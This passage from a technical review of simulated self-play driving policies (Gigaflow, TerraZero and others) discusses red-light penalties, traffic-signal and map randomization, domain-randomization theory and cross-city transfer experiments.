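In Gigaflow, γ is 0.999 and Δt is 0.3 s. The policy earns a reward of 1 for reaching each waypoint and the final destination, and a route has up to three waypoints, so V is at most about 4. The table leaves out the smaller reward terms and the risk of a collision.

| Red time left | Future reward lost by waiting | Penalty needed if V = 1 | Penalty needed if V = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
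| 10 s | 3.3% | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 30 s | 9.5% | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| 60 s | 18% | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| 120 s | 33% | 0.33 | 1.32 |

The penalties are uniform between 0 and 1, so the last column also gives the share of drivers who would gain by running the light. For drivers with four rewards ahead of them, that share is about 13% with 10 s of red left, 73% with a minute left, and 100% with two minutes left. Training with realistic reds would therefore teach many drivers to run them, including some with a substantial penalty.

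Cusumano-Towner and colleagues capped red lights at 10 s to prevent this. A vehicle that arrives at a random moment during a red waits about 3 s on average, so even a small penalty for running the light is enough to make it stop. They also switched off a small penalty for elapsed time whenever a vehicle was stationary, which makes the policy more likely to wait.

Real red lights often last longer than 10 s. The developers report that their policies still wait at the much longer reds that sometimes occur in benchmarks, which they attribute to the policies' "reactive nature". This is plausible because the policy has no memory. If the surrounding traffic has not changed, the policy receives much the same observation after a minute at a red light as after two seconds, and it has learned that in this situation the light will soon turn green. A policy with memory, such as SHRED's, could detect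 that a red had lasted longer than any in its training, and might then behave differently.

The developers do not break the result down by length of red. Their long self-play test offers a little indirect evidence about longer reds, because they ran it with CARLA's default lights. If the lights at a junction take turns, a red must last longer than the cross street's 10 s of green and 3 s of yellow combined, so vehicles in that test would have met longer reds than any in training. However, the test recorded only collisions and departures from the road, so it would have missed a vehicle that ran a red light without hitting anything.

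TerraZero uses a larger penalty instead of a cap. Wu and colleagues set γ to 0.99 with a step of 0.1 s, so a reward loses half its value in about 7 s, compared with about 3.5 minutes in Gigaflow. Such steep discounting would strongly favor running red lights if the penalty were small, but the penalty starts at 3 for every vehicle and rises with speed, while reaching a goal earns 1. Even a vehicle that reached one goal immediately and another every 10 s would have a V of only about 1.6, which is less than the minimum penalty. By the same calculation, running the light would therefore lower the vehicle's expected return however long the red lasts.

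TerraZero's fixed penalty gives all its learned drivers the same strong reason to stop, so they probably get less practice than Gigaflow's drivers at avoiding others that run red lights. In either system, a penalty works only if the simulator detects the violation. Some of Sisask and colleagues' vehicles avoided the penalty by driving around the stop line.

### TerraZero's three controllers

TerraZero can run its lights in three ways. The most realistic is the dual-ring plan, a standard from the US National Electrical Manufacturers Association (NEMA). It divides the movements at a junction into eight phases, usually a left turn and a through movement from each of four approaches. Two sequences, called rings, run four phases each, so two compatible movements, such as opposing left turns, can have green together. Every phase goes through green, yellow and a short all-red interval. A barrier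 separates the main street's phases from the side street's, and both rings have to cross it at the same moment, so conflicting movements never have green together.

The round-robin controller is simpler. It gives green to each approach in turn, one at a time. A driver with green faces no oncoming traffic, even when turning left, but everyone has to wait while every other approach gets green.

Wu and colleagues call their third option the Christmas controller, presumably because the lights change independently like those on a Christmas tree. Each stop line goes through red, green and yellow on its own schedule, with log-normal durations:

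duration = exp(μ + σZ)

Here Z is a random number from the standard normal distribution, μ sets the typical duration, and σ sets the spread. Most durations fall near the typical value, but there is no upper limit. For example, with a median of 8 s and σ = 0.5, about 3% of durations would exceed 20 s. Wu and colleagues do not give the values they used, so the share of long red lights in their training is unknown. They also do not describe random removals like Gigaflow's, although the policy's input includes a state for lights that are off or unknown.

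TerraZero also randomizes the starting phase of each junction. An episode lasts only 25.6 s, which is less than one full cycle at many real junctions. If every episode began with green for the main street, the policy would often encounter only the first part of the cycle, and the light might never turn green for a vehicle starting near the line on the side street.

TerraZero also randomizes, for each junction, whether its protected left turns become permissive. Signals stop oncoming traffic during a protected left turn, while a driver making a permissive one on green has to yield to it. Two junctions with the same layout can therefore require different behavior, and a policy that has memorized one of them as safe for turning will sometimes turn into oncoming traffic. This randomization should matter most under the dual-ring plan, because a green light under the Christmas controller never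 guarantees that oncoming traffic has red.

Both of TerraZero's main policies trained with the Christmas controller. Their benchmark scores therefore reflect training with uncoordinated signals and provide little evidence about the value of the realistic plan. The signals used to train these policies are closer to Gigaflow's than the choice of three controllers suggests.

### The cost of unrealistic signals

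Drivers save time by relying on right of way. Suppose a driver with a green light sees a car on the cross street, 40 m from its stop line and moving at 15 m/s. That car needs about 25 m to stop, so it doesn't have to brake yet. At a junction with coordinated signals, the driver can keep going because they can expect the other car to stop. A policy from Gigaflow has trained in traffic where such a car faces a red light only about 30% of the time, so the policy has good reason to slow down until the other car brakes. On an avenue with many junctions, the delays would add up, and drivers behind the policy's car might not expect it to slow for a green light.

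The habit also has benefits, since real drivers sometimes run red lights and a cautious policy is more likely to avoid hitting them. Its downside should be small when the cross traffic is already stationary, because the policy can observe that directly. The downside should be greatest in the few seconds when cross traffic is approaching a red light at speed and has not begun to brake.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues seem to have recognized that random lights affect how vehicles interact, since they used CARLA's default lights in the long self-play test "to promote conventional interactions at intersections". The low incident rate in that test is good evidence that a policy trained on random lights can drive safely with regular ones, but weak evidence about right of way, because every vehicle ran the same cautious policy and unnecessary slowing did not count as an incident.

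One way to reduce the cost would be to mix coordinated and independent signals in training. If a fraction q of junctions were coordinated and the rest worked like Gigaflow's, the probability that cross traffic had a red light when the driver had green would be roughly

q + (1 − q) × 0.30

This is 65% with q = 0.5 and 93% with q = 0.9. The policy would have more reason to trust a green light, but would still meet enough exceptions to learn to check. TerraZero already has the controllers for such a mixture.

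A designer could also label coordinated junctions for the policy, much as ASAM's two states distinguish permission to pass from an exclusive right to pass. The policy could then drive through those junctions less cautiously than others. This would require reliable information about every junction on the real road, and wrongly labeling a junction as coordinated would make the policy drive with too little caution where cross traffic might not stop.

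## The argument that combinations matter more than map count

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues train Gigaflow on 128 variants of only eight maps. They argue that random traffic lights "combinatorially" increase the number of distinct training environments, and that this prevents overfitting. Wu and colleagues similarly argue that one map gives TerraZero an "effectively unbounded supply" of training scenarios, because signals, road users, sizes and dynamics all vary independently. If they are right, a developer can train a policy for new roads by randomizing a few maps instead of collecting thousands.

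The argument for Gigaflow has three premises:

- Stretching and flipping eight maps gives the policy usefully different roads.
- Random signals multiply the number of distinct environments on those roads.
- A policy that trains in more distinct environments depends less on the peculiarities of any one map.

### What the map variants add

Gigaflow's map variants are affine transformations. Leaving aside shifts of the whole map, such a transformation moves every point (x, y) to

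x′ = ax + by

y′ = cx + dy

with the same four numbers a, b, c and d for the whole map. Rescaling, shearing, flipping and reflecting are all special cases. The 128 variants amount to 16 per original map on average, but the developers do not say how strongly they stretch or shear each one.

Rescaling changes lane widths and the radius of bends, so enlarging a map by 20% widens a 3.5 m lane to 4.2 m and increases a bend's radius from 10 m to 12 m. Shearing changes the angles between roads. With b = 0.2, a = d = 1 and c = 0, roads that crossed at right angles now meet at 79° and 101°. Reflection swaps left and right, so right-hand traffic becomes left-hand traffic if the lane directions move with the geometry. This may be the most useful change, because the nuPlan benchmark includes Singapore, where traffic drives on the left.

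Other variants are partly or wholly redundant. The policy observes the road relative to its own position and heading, so rotating a whole map does not change its input. A map flipped left to right differs from the same map flipped top to bottom only by a half-turn, so the policy gets the same input from both. Rescaling a map partly duplicates randomizing vehicle size. A 4.5 m car fits the road on a map enlarged by 20% exactly as a 3.75 m car fits the original, although its stopping distance does not grow with the map.

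Affine transformations also leave every connection intact, so a T-junction remains a T-junction and merging lanes still merge. Wu and colleagues describe Gigaflow's maps as "affine variants of one fixed network". Gigaflow starts from eight separate maps, not one, but the description is otherwise fair because the variants contain no layout that the originals lack.

### Counting signal patterns

Each Gigaflow light can be absent, cycling or always green. A junction with four lights therefore has

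3⁴ = 81

possible patterns, and ten such junctions have

81¹⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹

before any differences in timing. Training lasts about 10¹² steps, counting each vehicle's steps separately. That is enough for roughly 11 million full-length episodes with an average number of vehicles. Even if every episode had a new pattern, the policy would meet only about one in a trillion of them. TerraZero's count grows in the same way: a scene can include any subset of eight kinds of scripted road user, which alone gives 256 mixtures.

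Random signals do multiply the number of environments, but 10¹⁹ is a poor guide to how much they reduce overfitting, partly because the patterns are far from equally likely. With Gigaflow's removal rates, all four lights are absent at a junction in about 36% of episodes, all four cycle normally in 21%, and one is missing while the other three cycle in 22%. These cases cover only six of the 81 patterns but account for about 80% of episodes.

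A vehicle also meets one junction at a time, and while it waits there, the lights at the other nine matter only if they cause a queue that reaches it. To cope with every pattern at each of the ten junctions, the policy has to handle 10 × 81 = 810 combinations of junction and pattern, rather than 10¹⁹.

Many of these combinations call for the same action. A driver facing a red light should stop regardless of the other three lights, so 27 patterns reduce to one case. A light stuck on green looks the same as a cycling light in its green phase. For a driver who goes only by their own light, a junction has four cases: red, yellow, green and no light.

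Inconsequential changes can produce even more combinations. In training, Gigaflow hides 40% of the 80 road-edge points in a vehicle's view, and there are about 2 × 10²² ways to do this. That produces more distinct inputs at a single spot than the signals do across ten junctions, although the road is the same every time.

### Breaking the link between place and action

A stronger version of the argument is that overfitting to a place helps a policy when the place is correlated with the right action, as at the junction described earlier, where the light is nearly always red when a vehicle arrives.

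With Gigaflow's randomization, that light is red only about 20% of the time, because it cycles normally in about half of episodes and is red for about 40% of its cycle. The same is true of every other light:

P(red | place) = P(red)

A policy that always stops is now wrong 80% of the time and one that always goes is wrong 20%, so only a policy that responds to the light can be right every time.

This effect depends on the light's color being independent of its location, and it needs very few patterns. If a coin toss decided whether a light was red or green, the light would have only two states, but its location would no longer predict its color at all. The policy could still memorize this junction if the light there were nearly always red, even if the other lights on the map had 10¹⁹ possible patterns.

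The same reasoning applies to vehicle size and traffic. A fixed steering pattern stops working well when the vehicle's size changes, and a habit of pulling out at a usually empty junction fails when a car is coming. If signals, vehicle sizes and traffic all vary at a given location, the policy can infer little from the location alone beyond the shape of the road, which it needs to know anyway.

It also helps that the policy observes only nearby features relative to its own vehicle, with no coordinates or map name. Gigaflow stores the map features for every meter of lane, so its 136 km of lanes supply about 136,000 views of the road, or about 2.2 million across the 128 variants. But neighboring views overlap almost completely. On an ordinary road with two edges, the 80 road-edge points trace about 40 m, and 136 km contains only about 3,400 stretches of that length. That is still much more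 variety than one might expect from eight maps, and a new town is likely to contain many similar stretches.

A large enough network could still memorize the training maps by learning a separate rule for each stretch of road, such as "at this bend, stop if the light is red". It would obey every light on those maps but have no rule for a new street. The argument assumes that training instead produces one rule that works everywhere. This is plausible for a network of three million parameters, since a single rule is simpler than thousands, but it does not follow from the number of environments.

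### Other variation that shares the credit

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues randomize much more than signals, vehicles and maps. The main additions are:

| What varies | Range | Effect at a fixed place |
|---|---|---|
| Route | A goal anywhere on the map and up to three waypoints | Vehicles leave the same junction in different directions |
| Distance at which a goal counts as reached | 2–12 m | Some vehicles must follow the route more exactly |
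| Number of vehicles | 1–150 per world | The road may be empty or jammed |
| Collision penalty | 0–3, plus 0.1 for each m/s of speed | Some drivers take more risks |
| Penalty for leaving the road | 0–3 | Some drivers cut closer to the edge |
| Preferred position in the lane | Up to 0.5 m either side of the center | Vehicles use different parts of the lane |
| Inattentive drivers | Up to 5% | Some vehicles occasionally fail to detect others |
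| Suddenly braking drivers | Up to 10% | The vehicle ahead may stop without warning |

Random routes would weaken the link between place and action even if every light kept a fixed schedule, because one vehicle might turn left where the next goes straight. They also change what the policy observes, since each lane point includes its distance to the next goal. Varying traffic density makes it harder still to treat a street as familiar. Lane length per vehicle ranges from about 27 m, with 150 vehicles on the smallest original map, to 40 km, with one vehicle on the largest.

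The random reward weights make drivers behave differently in identical surroundings. To measure this, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues ran 200 random settings in various nuPlan scenes and grouped the resulting paths. The preferred position in the lane explained the most variation, followed by the distance at which a goal counted as reached. Neither the collision penalty nor the red-light penalty was among the six most influential settings. In ordinary scenes, the weights therefore seem to vary lane choice and position more than willingness to take risks.

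The erratic drivers use the same policy as the other drivers between lapses, and nothing in the policy's input identifies them. The developers discard the erratic drivers' experience when updating the network, so the policy learns to drive among inattentive vehicles without learning from their mistakes as if they were its own.

Hiding map points may help the policy generalize as much as randomizing the signals does. The developers say that hiding points saves memory, imitates sensor noise and prevents overfitting. It also discourages memorization more directly than the signals do, because a policy can't easily recognize a place by its exact arrangement of points when 40% of them are missing.

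Gigaflow combines many kinds of variation, so its success on new maps does not establish that the random signals caused it. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that training on arbitrary signals helps on nuPlan because the recorded signal states there often contain errors. A policy could improve for that reason and still depend just as heavily on the shapes of its training roads.

### Roads that no combination supplies

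Changing the signals doesn't create new road topology, which is how lanes and junctions connect. If none of the eight maps had a five-way junction, none of the 10¹⁹ signal patterns would add one. Switching off the lights turns a signalized junction into an uncontrolled one, which changes the rules but not the layout.

Obstacles come closer to changing the layout. Gigaflow represents them as vehicles that never move, which can narrow a road or close a lane. The policy then has to merge or find another route where the street was open in the previous episode. But obstacles cannot add an exit or a lane.

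How much this matters depends on how much of a new layout is familiar. At a five-way junction, a policy trained on four-way junctions would recognize the stop line, the curve of each turning lane and the cars approaching from the side. But it would have no practice with traffic from a fifth direction or with choosing between two exits on the same side. Adding maps can provide that practice, unlike adding signal patterns.

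Wu and colleagues trained their driving policy on many maps, so their main results do not settle whether a few maps are enough. In their separate transfer tests, which are more relevant, scores barely changed with the source of the training maps.

### The objective and the need for coverage

Like Peng and colleagues' robot arm, Gigaflow's policy maximizes the expected return over random parameters:

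J(π) = E_{m,g,v,c} [ E_τ [ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ] ]

Here m is the map variant, g the signal settings, v the vehicle's size and dynamics, and c everything else, including routes, traffic and reward weights. As before, τ is the resulting sequence of states and actions. Because the simulator draws most of these parameters independently, the average covers their combinations. The map variant m has only 128 possible values, while most of the other parameters vary continuously.

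Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, studied when maximizing such an average produces a good policy for one particular target. They treat each setting of the parameters as a separate world and assume that the target is among them. They measure the policy's shortfall in the target world as

Gap(π) = V* − V^π

where V* is the best return that any policy could achieve there and V^π is the return of the trained policy. They also assume that training finds the best possible policy for the average. If there are M equally likely worlds and the policy acts for H steps, the gap is at most of the order of

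D √(M³ H log(MH))

where D is a limit on the expected number of steps needed to get from any situation to any other. The gap grows more slowly than H, so the loss per step approaches zero over a long run.

This guarantee weakens as the number of worlds, M, grows. Doubling M raises the bound about 2.8 times, and with M = 10¹⁹ the bound is far larger than the worst loss any policy could have. One step of the proof shows why. Suppose some policy loses at most C in every world. The trained policy has at least as high an average return, so its losses across all M worlds add up to at most MC. In the worst case, all of that loss occurs in the target world. With more worlds, a large loss in one of them lowers the policy's average return less.

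This is an upper limit on the loss, so it does not prove that more variety makes policies worse. But the theorem also does not support the idea that having many environments is valuable in itself.

When the parameters are continuous, the main term of the bound is inversely proportional to the probability of drawing a world close to the target during training. Combining several kinds of randomization can lower that probability. About 15% of Gigaflow's vehicles are roughly car-sized, and about 21% of its four-light junctions have all their lights cycling. Only about 3% of encounters combine the two, although that is what an ordinary car meets at an ordinary junction. Over a trillion training steps, 3% is still plenty of practice. But if the target contains a junction unlike anything on the eight maps, the probability is zero and the bound provides no guarantee.

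*Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) uses the same definition of the gap as earlier theory and also assumes coverage, meaning that some setting of the simulator's parameters can reproduce the real environment.

Other assumptions fit driving poorly. A finite D means that the policy can always recover, but no sequence of actions undoes a serious crash. Chen and colleagues prove that without a finite D, the loss can grow in proportion to H. They also assume that the worlds stay fixed during training, whereas in self-play the surrounding drivers change whenever the policy does.

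Even with good coverage, if a policy crashes only in combinations that make up 1% of episodes, the crashes may barely lower its average return. Some robotics methods therefore optimize for performance in the worst part of the range. He and Xu judge that this caution helps when the target is unknown and failure has serious consequences, but otherwise reduces performance unnecessarily. They also note that developers still choose randomization ranges largely by experiment.

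### The need for memory

The policy in Chen and colleagues' theorem uses its memory of what has happened so far to work out which world it is in. They say that without memory, a policy's loss in the worst case grows at least as fast as H.

Gigaflow's policy has no memory, and it cannot observe other drivers' temperaments or the timing of traffic lights. A driver with memory could keep a longer gap behind a car that had just braked for no reason, but Gigaflow's policy has to treat that car like any other of the same size, position and speed. The theorem therefore doesn't cover Gigaflow, so evidence that its policy generalizes has to come from tests.

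Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, show that training on too few environments leaves information hidden from a policy, even if it observes everything around it. Many possible worlds match everything the policy met in training but differ elsewhere, and on a new map it cannot tell which of them it is in. The best policy for this situation generally needs memory, and the best policy without memory may need to act partly at random. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy trained to be optimal in any one of the possible worlds can do arbitrarily badly by comparison.

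A guessing game showed the value of memory. The policy had to name the item of clothing in a picture and lost a point for each wrong answer until it got the right one. A standard algorithm learned to name the training pictures correctly, but when it was wrong about a new picture, it repeated the same answer indefinitely. A version that ruled out each wrong answer and tried the next did equally well in training and better on new pictures. A car without memory could similarly keep repeating a maneuver that had just failed to get it around an obstacle.

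Ghosh and colleagues' main example is a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in every zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map. Training favors the maps because the robot can learn to read every one in the training zoos perfectly. In a new zoo it may misread the map, and looking through the windows would have worked better.

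A policy can handle a junction by memorizing it or by checking the light and the cross traffic. On fixed training maps with fixed signals, memorizing could work very well. Random signals and traffic make memorized answers fail during training, so checking becomes the better strategy there as well as on new roads. This is a better explanation than the number of patterns for how randomization could prevent overfitting, but it applies only to what the simulator varies. If a lane always ends 300 m after a certain bend, the policy can still benefit from memorizing that.

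Long training on a few fixed layouts can make a policy worse on new ones. Ghosh and colleagues found this in a maze game from Procgen, a set of video games with computer-generated levels. They trained a policy on only 50 levels using PPO, the type of reinforcement learning algorithm that Gigaflow also uses. The policy's score on new levels fell as training went on, and ended below that of the untrained policy. This result doesn't predict how Gigaflow will perform, because the policy learned from images and Ghosh and colleagues did not randomize conditions within each level the way Gigaflow does on each map.

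## Controlled experiments on map count and randomization

Training on more levels narrowed the generalization gap in Procgen, the set of video games in which long training on only 50 levels had made a policy worse on new ones. In MetaDrive, a driving simulator that assembles road networks from pieces such as ramps and roundabouts, policies trained on more generated maps also drove better on new maps. These results support adding maps. To find out whether randomization can have the same effect, researchers would have to vary the number of maps and the amount of randomization separately. The main driving experiments have each varied only one of the two.

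### Adding recorded scenes

*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) trained policies on 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 scenes from the Waymo dataset and tested them on 10,000 scenes not used in training. Each vehicle starts from its recorded position and has nine seconds to get within 2 m of where the human driver ended up. The reward is 1 for reaching that point, with a penalty of 0.75 for each collision or contact with a road edge. One network with about 50,000 parameters controls up to 64 vehicles in a scene.

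With 10,000 training scenes or more, the difference between training scenes and unseen scenes was no longer significant. The results for 10,000 were:

| Share of vehicles, averaged over scenes | Training scenes | Unseen scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 99.84% | 99.81% |
| Collided | 0.38% | 0.44% |
| Left the road | 0.26% | 0.31% |

These averages overstate the policy's performance, because many vehicles start next to their goals and only have to stay put. Among the other vehicles, 99.4% reach their goals, 0.5% collide and 0.6% leave the road. About 9% of the unseen scenes contain at least one failure, and Cornelisse and colleagues estimate that the vehicles crash roughly once every 30 minutes of driving.

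The gap closed with very little of the randomization that Gigaflow uses. All vehicles share the same reward weights and range of actions, and the scenes contain no traffic lights, pedestrians or cyclists. When more than 200 road points are in view, the policy receives a random selection of them, which may discourage memorization in the same way as Gigaflow's hidden map points. The rest of the variety comes from the recordings. A developer with 10,000 scenes may therefore not need to randomize signals or dynamics to train a policy that drives well in similar scenes. The experiment does not show whether randomization would have helped the policies trained on only 100 scenes.

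Network size probably matters too. With 10,000 training scenes, the network has about five parameters per scene, too few to store a separate rule for each vehicle in each scene. With 100 scenes, it has 500 per scene. Gigaflow's much larger policy has nearly 900 parameters for each 40 m stretch of road on its original maps, which contain about 3,400 such stretches. This ratio is a crude measure of the capacity to memorize, but it suggests that Gigaflow is more likely to overfit and has a greater need for a countermeasure.

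An earlier experiment in the same simulator also suggests that policies reuse what they learn. Kazemkhani, Pandya and colleagues (2024) found in *GPUDrive* that the time required to solve scenes fell as the dataset grew, which would not happen if a policy learned every scene separately. They also estimated that no policy could reach more than about 98% of the goals, because mislabeled road edges cut some vehicles off from their goals. In the later experiment, a vehicle that crosses an edge is penalized but keeps driving, which may be how the policy exceeded this limit. These labeling errors affect both training and unseen scenes, so they lower the scores on both without widening the gap between them.

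Adding more scenes helps only with situations that appear in the recordings. Among the scenes with the worst failure rates, 15% involve roundabouts, and many others involve tight corners, narrow lane entries or parking lots. When Cornelisse and colleagues tested an unfamiliar maneuver by moving the goals in 13 scenes to points behind the vehicles, the share of vehicles that reached their goals fell from 100% to 53.5%. In the recordings, only 0.7% of vehicles make a U-turn and 1.1% reverse, mostly to pull out of a parking space.

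Another 15 minutes of training on the same 13 scenes brought the rate back to 100%. This shows that the network can learn the maneuver, but not that it can perform it in other scenes. Gigaflow assigns random goals, so its training includes U-turns on every map from the start. For rare maneuvers, varying the task on existing streets may help more than adding a thousand more recorded streets.

### TerraZero's transfer study

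Wu and colleagues kept the rest of their training recipe but varied the source of the maps, training one policy on each of five sources: Waymo, all four nuPlan cities, the US cities in nuPlan, Las Vegas alone, and five CARLA towns. Each policy trained for fewer steps than the ones they submitted to benchmarks. They then tested every policy, without further training, on scenes from Waymo, Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. They could not test on CARLA because its maps come without recordings of human driving. They used about 100 scenes for each of the 25 pairings of training source and test set.

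They scored each pairing on realism and safety. For realism, they used the 2024 edition of WOSAC, restricted to vehicles, and gave the vehicles random goals. For safety, the policy drove one car while all other road users replayed their recorded movements. The safety score comes from the planning benchmark NAVSIM v2 and is the lowest of four sub-scores: at-fault collisions, staying on the drivable area, direction of travel and time to collision.

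The source of the training maps made little difference on average. The policy trained on CARLA's five artificial towns scored lowest, with a mean realism of 0.720 and a mean safety of 0.722 over the five targets. The highest means were 0.731 for realism, from the policy trained on Waymo, and 0.740 for safety, both from policies trained on recorded maps.

The policies differ somewhat more on some sets of scenes than they do on average. On Waymo scenes, the Waymo-trained policy scored 0.745 for realism, 0.032 higher than the nuPlan-trained policy's 0.713. The Waymo-trained policy also led in Singapore, by 0.753 to 0.748, even though only the nuPlan maps include Singapore.

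The target city affected scores much more than the training source did. Mean realism was 0.684 in Boston and 0.760 in Pittsburgh. Mean safety was 0.544 in Las Vegas but between 0.82 and 0.83 in the other nuPlan cities. The policy trained only on Las Vegas had no clear advantage there, since all five policies scored within 0.025 of one another. Wu and colleagues attribute Boston's low realism largely to faulty road edges in the converted maps, which place even the recorded human drivers off the road unusually often.

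Each policy's average safety score covers about 500 scenes. If the score behaves like a pass rate, that average has a standard error of about 0.02, so the test may not reliably detect a difference of 0.05 between two policies. The comparison is more precise if all policies drove the same scenes.

Realism scores also fall within a narrow range. On the 2023 edition of WOSAC, a policy that leaves every vehicle standing still scores 0.501 and TerraZero scores 0.632. As a rough guide, a difference of 0.011 is about a twelfth of the gap between these scores.

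A larger test had a similar result for recorded maps. On the full 2024 edition, TerraZero's traffic policy scored 0.740 for vehicle realism after training on Waymo maps and 0.733 after training on nuPlan maps, although the nuPlan version trained for only a third as many epochs. Wu and colleagues did not run this test on the CARLA-trained policy, so the evidence that five towns are enough comes only from the smaller study.

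### Driving on the left in Singapore

Four of the five sources contain only right-hand traffic, yet Singapore, where traffic drives on the left, was among the highest-scoring targets, averaging 0.743 for realism and 0.833 for safety. The safety score is the lowest of four sub-scores, one of which is direction of travel, so driving on the wrong side cannot have been common.

Starting in a left-hand lane helps the vehicles, and TerraZero's standard method of choosing random goals follows the lanes forward from the starting point, so the goal is usually on the correct side too. The realism test lasts eight seconds, which is often too short for the maneuvers that differ most between left-hand and right-hand driving, such as entering a roundabout clockwise or turning right across oncoming traffic. The result is therefore good evidence that the policies follow the local lanes over short distances,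 but weaker evidence that they could complete a whole trip in Singapore.

### Whether randomization explains the result

Wu and colleagues conclude that transfer quality depends on randomization, not on the amount of map data. Their results support the claim that more map data made little difference. But all five policies were trained with randomization, so the study cannot show how they would have performed without it.

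Let S(m, r) be the score on new roads after training on a set of maps m, with randomization r either on or off. The study estimates

S(many, on) − S(few, on) ≈ 0.01 to 0.02

If randomization makes up for a shortage of maps, then the same difference without randomization,

S(many, off) − S(few, off)

must be much larger. If it were also about 0.01, five towns would be enough for any policy trained this way, and randomization would deserve no credit for the result. Cornelisse and colleagues provide a partial answer from a different system:

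| | Few maps or scenes | Many maps or scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Little randomization | Cornelisse and colleagues: smaller sets leave a gap | Cornelisse and colleagues: no significant gap from 10,000 scenes |
| Heavy randomization | Wu and colleagues: 0.720 realism, 0.722 safety | Wu and colleagues: up to 0.731 realism, 0.740 safety |

The pattern fits the idea that randomization can replace maps, but the two groups also used different networks, rewards, goals and scores. Map counts are also hard to compare across rows, because one CARLA town contains kilometers of connected road, while a recorded Waymo scene covers only the surroundings of one nine-second drive.

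Other parts of TerraZero's training setup could also explain the small differences. The policy observes only nearby road segments, and five towns may contain most of the local road shapes it encounters in a short test. Random starting points and goals make it drive those roads in many ways. Its inputs and reward also encourage it to follow the local lane direction on any map. The five towns and nuPlan's 262,000 scenes also differ less in variety than their counts suggest, because the scenes come from only four cities and must overlap heavily.

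A decisive experiment would train four policies in the same simulator for the same number of steps, one for each combination of few or many maps with randomization on or off. Wu and colleagues could run it because their simulator lets developers switch each kind of randomization on or off separately. Further runs could turn off randomization for only vehicle size, only dynamics or only traffic signals.

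### A measured loss between cities

Some policies transfer less easily than TerraZero's. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani et al., 2026) started with policies trained to imitate recorded human drivers (behavior cloning). It used 3,200 training scenes and 800 test scenes from each nuPlan city. A policy succeeded if it reached the recorded driver's endpoint within nine seconds.

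| Training city | Success at home | Success in the other city | Success on the other city's mirrored maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 55.8% | 42.3% in Singapore | 44.0% |
| Singapore | 55.5% | 36.7% in Boston | 38.2% |

The Boston policy lost 13.5 percentage points in Singapore. Mirroring Singapore's maps so that traffic kept right recovered only 1.7 of those points, so most of the loss must have another cause. The failures suggest road geometry, since the policy left the road in 36% of its attempts in Singapore and collided in about 4%. Training on reflected maps, as Gigaflow does, may therefore not be enough to prepare a policy for left-hand traffic.

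Some failures came from driving on the wrong side. In one example, two cars under the Boston policy drifted to their right and collided head-on after 3.3 seconds. Both had started from recorded positions with goals on the correct side, much as in TerraZero's test. Such starting positions and goals are therefore not enough to make every policy keep left, which strengthens TerraZero's result.

Wang and colleagues then adapted the policy to the new city with a method they call NOMAD. They built a simulator from Singapore's maps, speed limits and approximate traffic density, and filled it with randomly placed vehicles and goals. The policy practiced there through self-play for a billion steps. Its objective was

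J(π) = R(π) − 0.08 · D(π⁰, π)

where R is the usual reinforcement learning objective, π⁰ is the original Boston policy, and D grows as the new policy π stops taking actions that were likely under π⁰. This penalty preserves human-like habits from Boston unless abandoning them pays off.

After adaptation, success in Singapore rose to between 87% and 94%, depending on which saved version of the policy the researchers chose. Off-road failures fell from 36% to 0.9%. Adapting a policy from Boston to Pittsburgh, both of which have right-hand traffic, brought a similar improvement.

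Less than half of this improvement came from recovering the performance lost by changing cities. Behavior cloning was weak even without that change, reaching only 55.5% in Singapore when trained on the city's own recordings. A fairer comparison is with a policy trained with cloning and self-play in Boston and tested in Singapore. It did better than the cloned policy but leveled off well below NOMAD. Wang and colleagues conclude that what a policy learns through self-play is largely specific to the city where it trains.

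That conclusion conflicts with TerraZero's study, in which the policy trained only on Las Vegas did about as well elsewhere as the other policies. Differences in randomization could explain the conflict. The Boston policy was trained with the same simple reward for every vehicle and without TerraZero's random vehicle dynamics or scripted road users, so its results are the closest thing to the comparison Wu and colleagues left out.

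But several other differences could explain it as well:

- The Boston policy began by imitating drivers who keep right, and the penalty D discouraged it from changing those habits. TerraZero's policies started from nothing.
- It practiced on 3,200 recorded scenes, while Las Vegas alone supplies a large share of nuPlan's 262,000. NOMAD used eight generated scenes for each of its 3,200 map segments, so it had more varied starts and goals as well as the right maps.
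- Success required reaching a particular place in time. Neither of TerraZero's scores requires this, and about a third of the cloned policy's failures in Singapore were simple timeouts.

NOMAD also provides evidence that, for this task, having the right roads in training matters more than having realistic traffic on them. Its generated traffic looked little like real traffic. The typical distance to the nearest vehicle was 124 m, compared with 27 m in the test scenes, and a simple classifier could tell the two kinds of scene apart almost perfectly. The adapted policy still drove well among the recorded starting positions. Moderate errors in traffic density made almost no difference, although large ones reduced success.

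### Longer training on the same maps

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues kept Gigaflow's maps and randomization fixed and tested the policy at different stages of training. They illustrate its progress with examples from the driving benchmarks after 10 billion, 100 billion and 1 trillion steps, when the vehicles had covered 3 million, 90 million and 1.6 billion km. Scores on all three benchmarks rose past the previous records and then leveled off.

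Some skills develop slowly, as a diagnostic scene shows. Road closures force three streams of traffic into one without traffic lights. At first, only the vehicles turning right got through. With more training, the policy also learned unprotected left turns and U-turns, and after a trillion steps every vehicle succeeded reliably.

This progress contrasts with the decline in Ghosh and colleagues' Procgen experiment. If the policy had increasingly memorized its eight maps, its benchmark performance should have declined similarly. It did not, which is good evidence that Gigaflow's training as a whole prevents severe overfitting. We can't tell which part of the training is responsible, because the random signals, random vehicles, random routes and hidden map points were all present throughout.

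Slow improvement during training also complicates comparisons between systems. A policy that has trained for a billion steps may fail on new roads because it has not yet learned to merge, regardless of which maps or randomization it trained with. Sisask and colleagues trained on a single map of Tartu and fell short of Gigaflow on CARLA and Waymax, but they name reward design and too much reliance on other drivers' cooperation as likely causes, so their result is weak evidence about the effect of map count.

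### Removing perturbations in DriveZero

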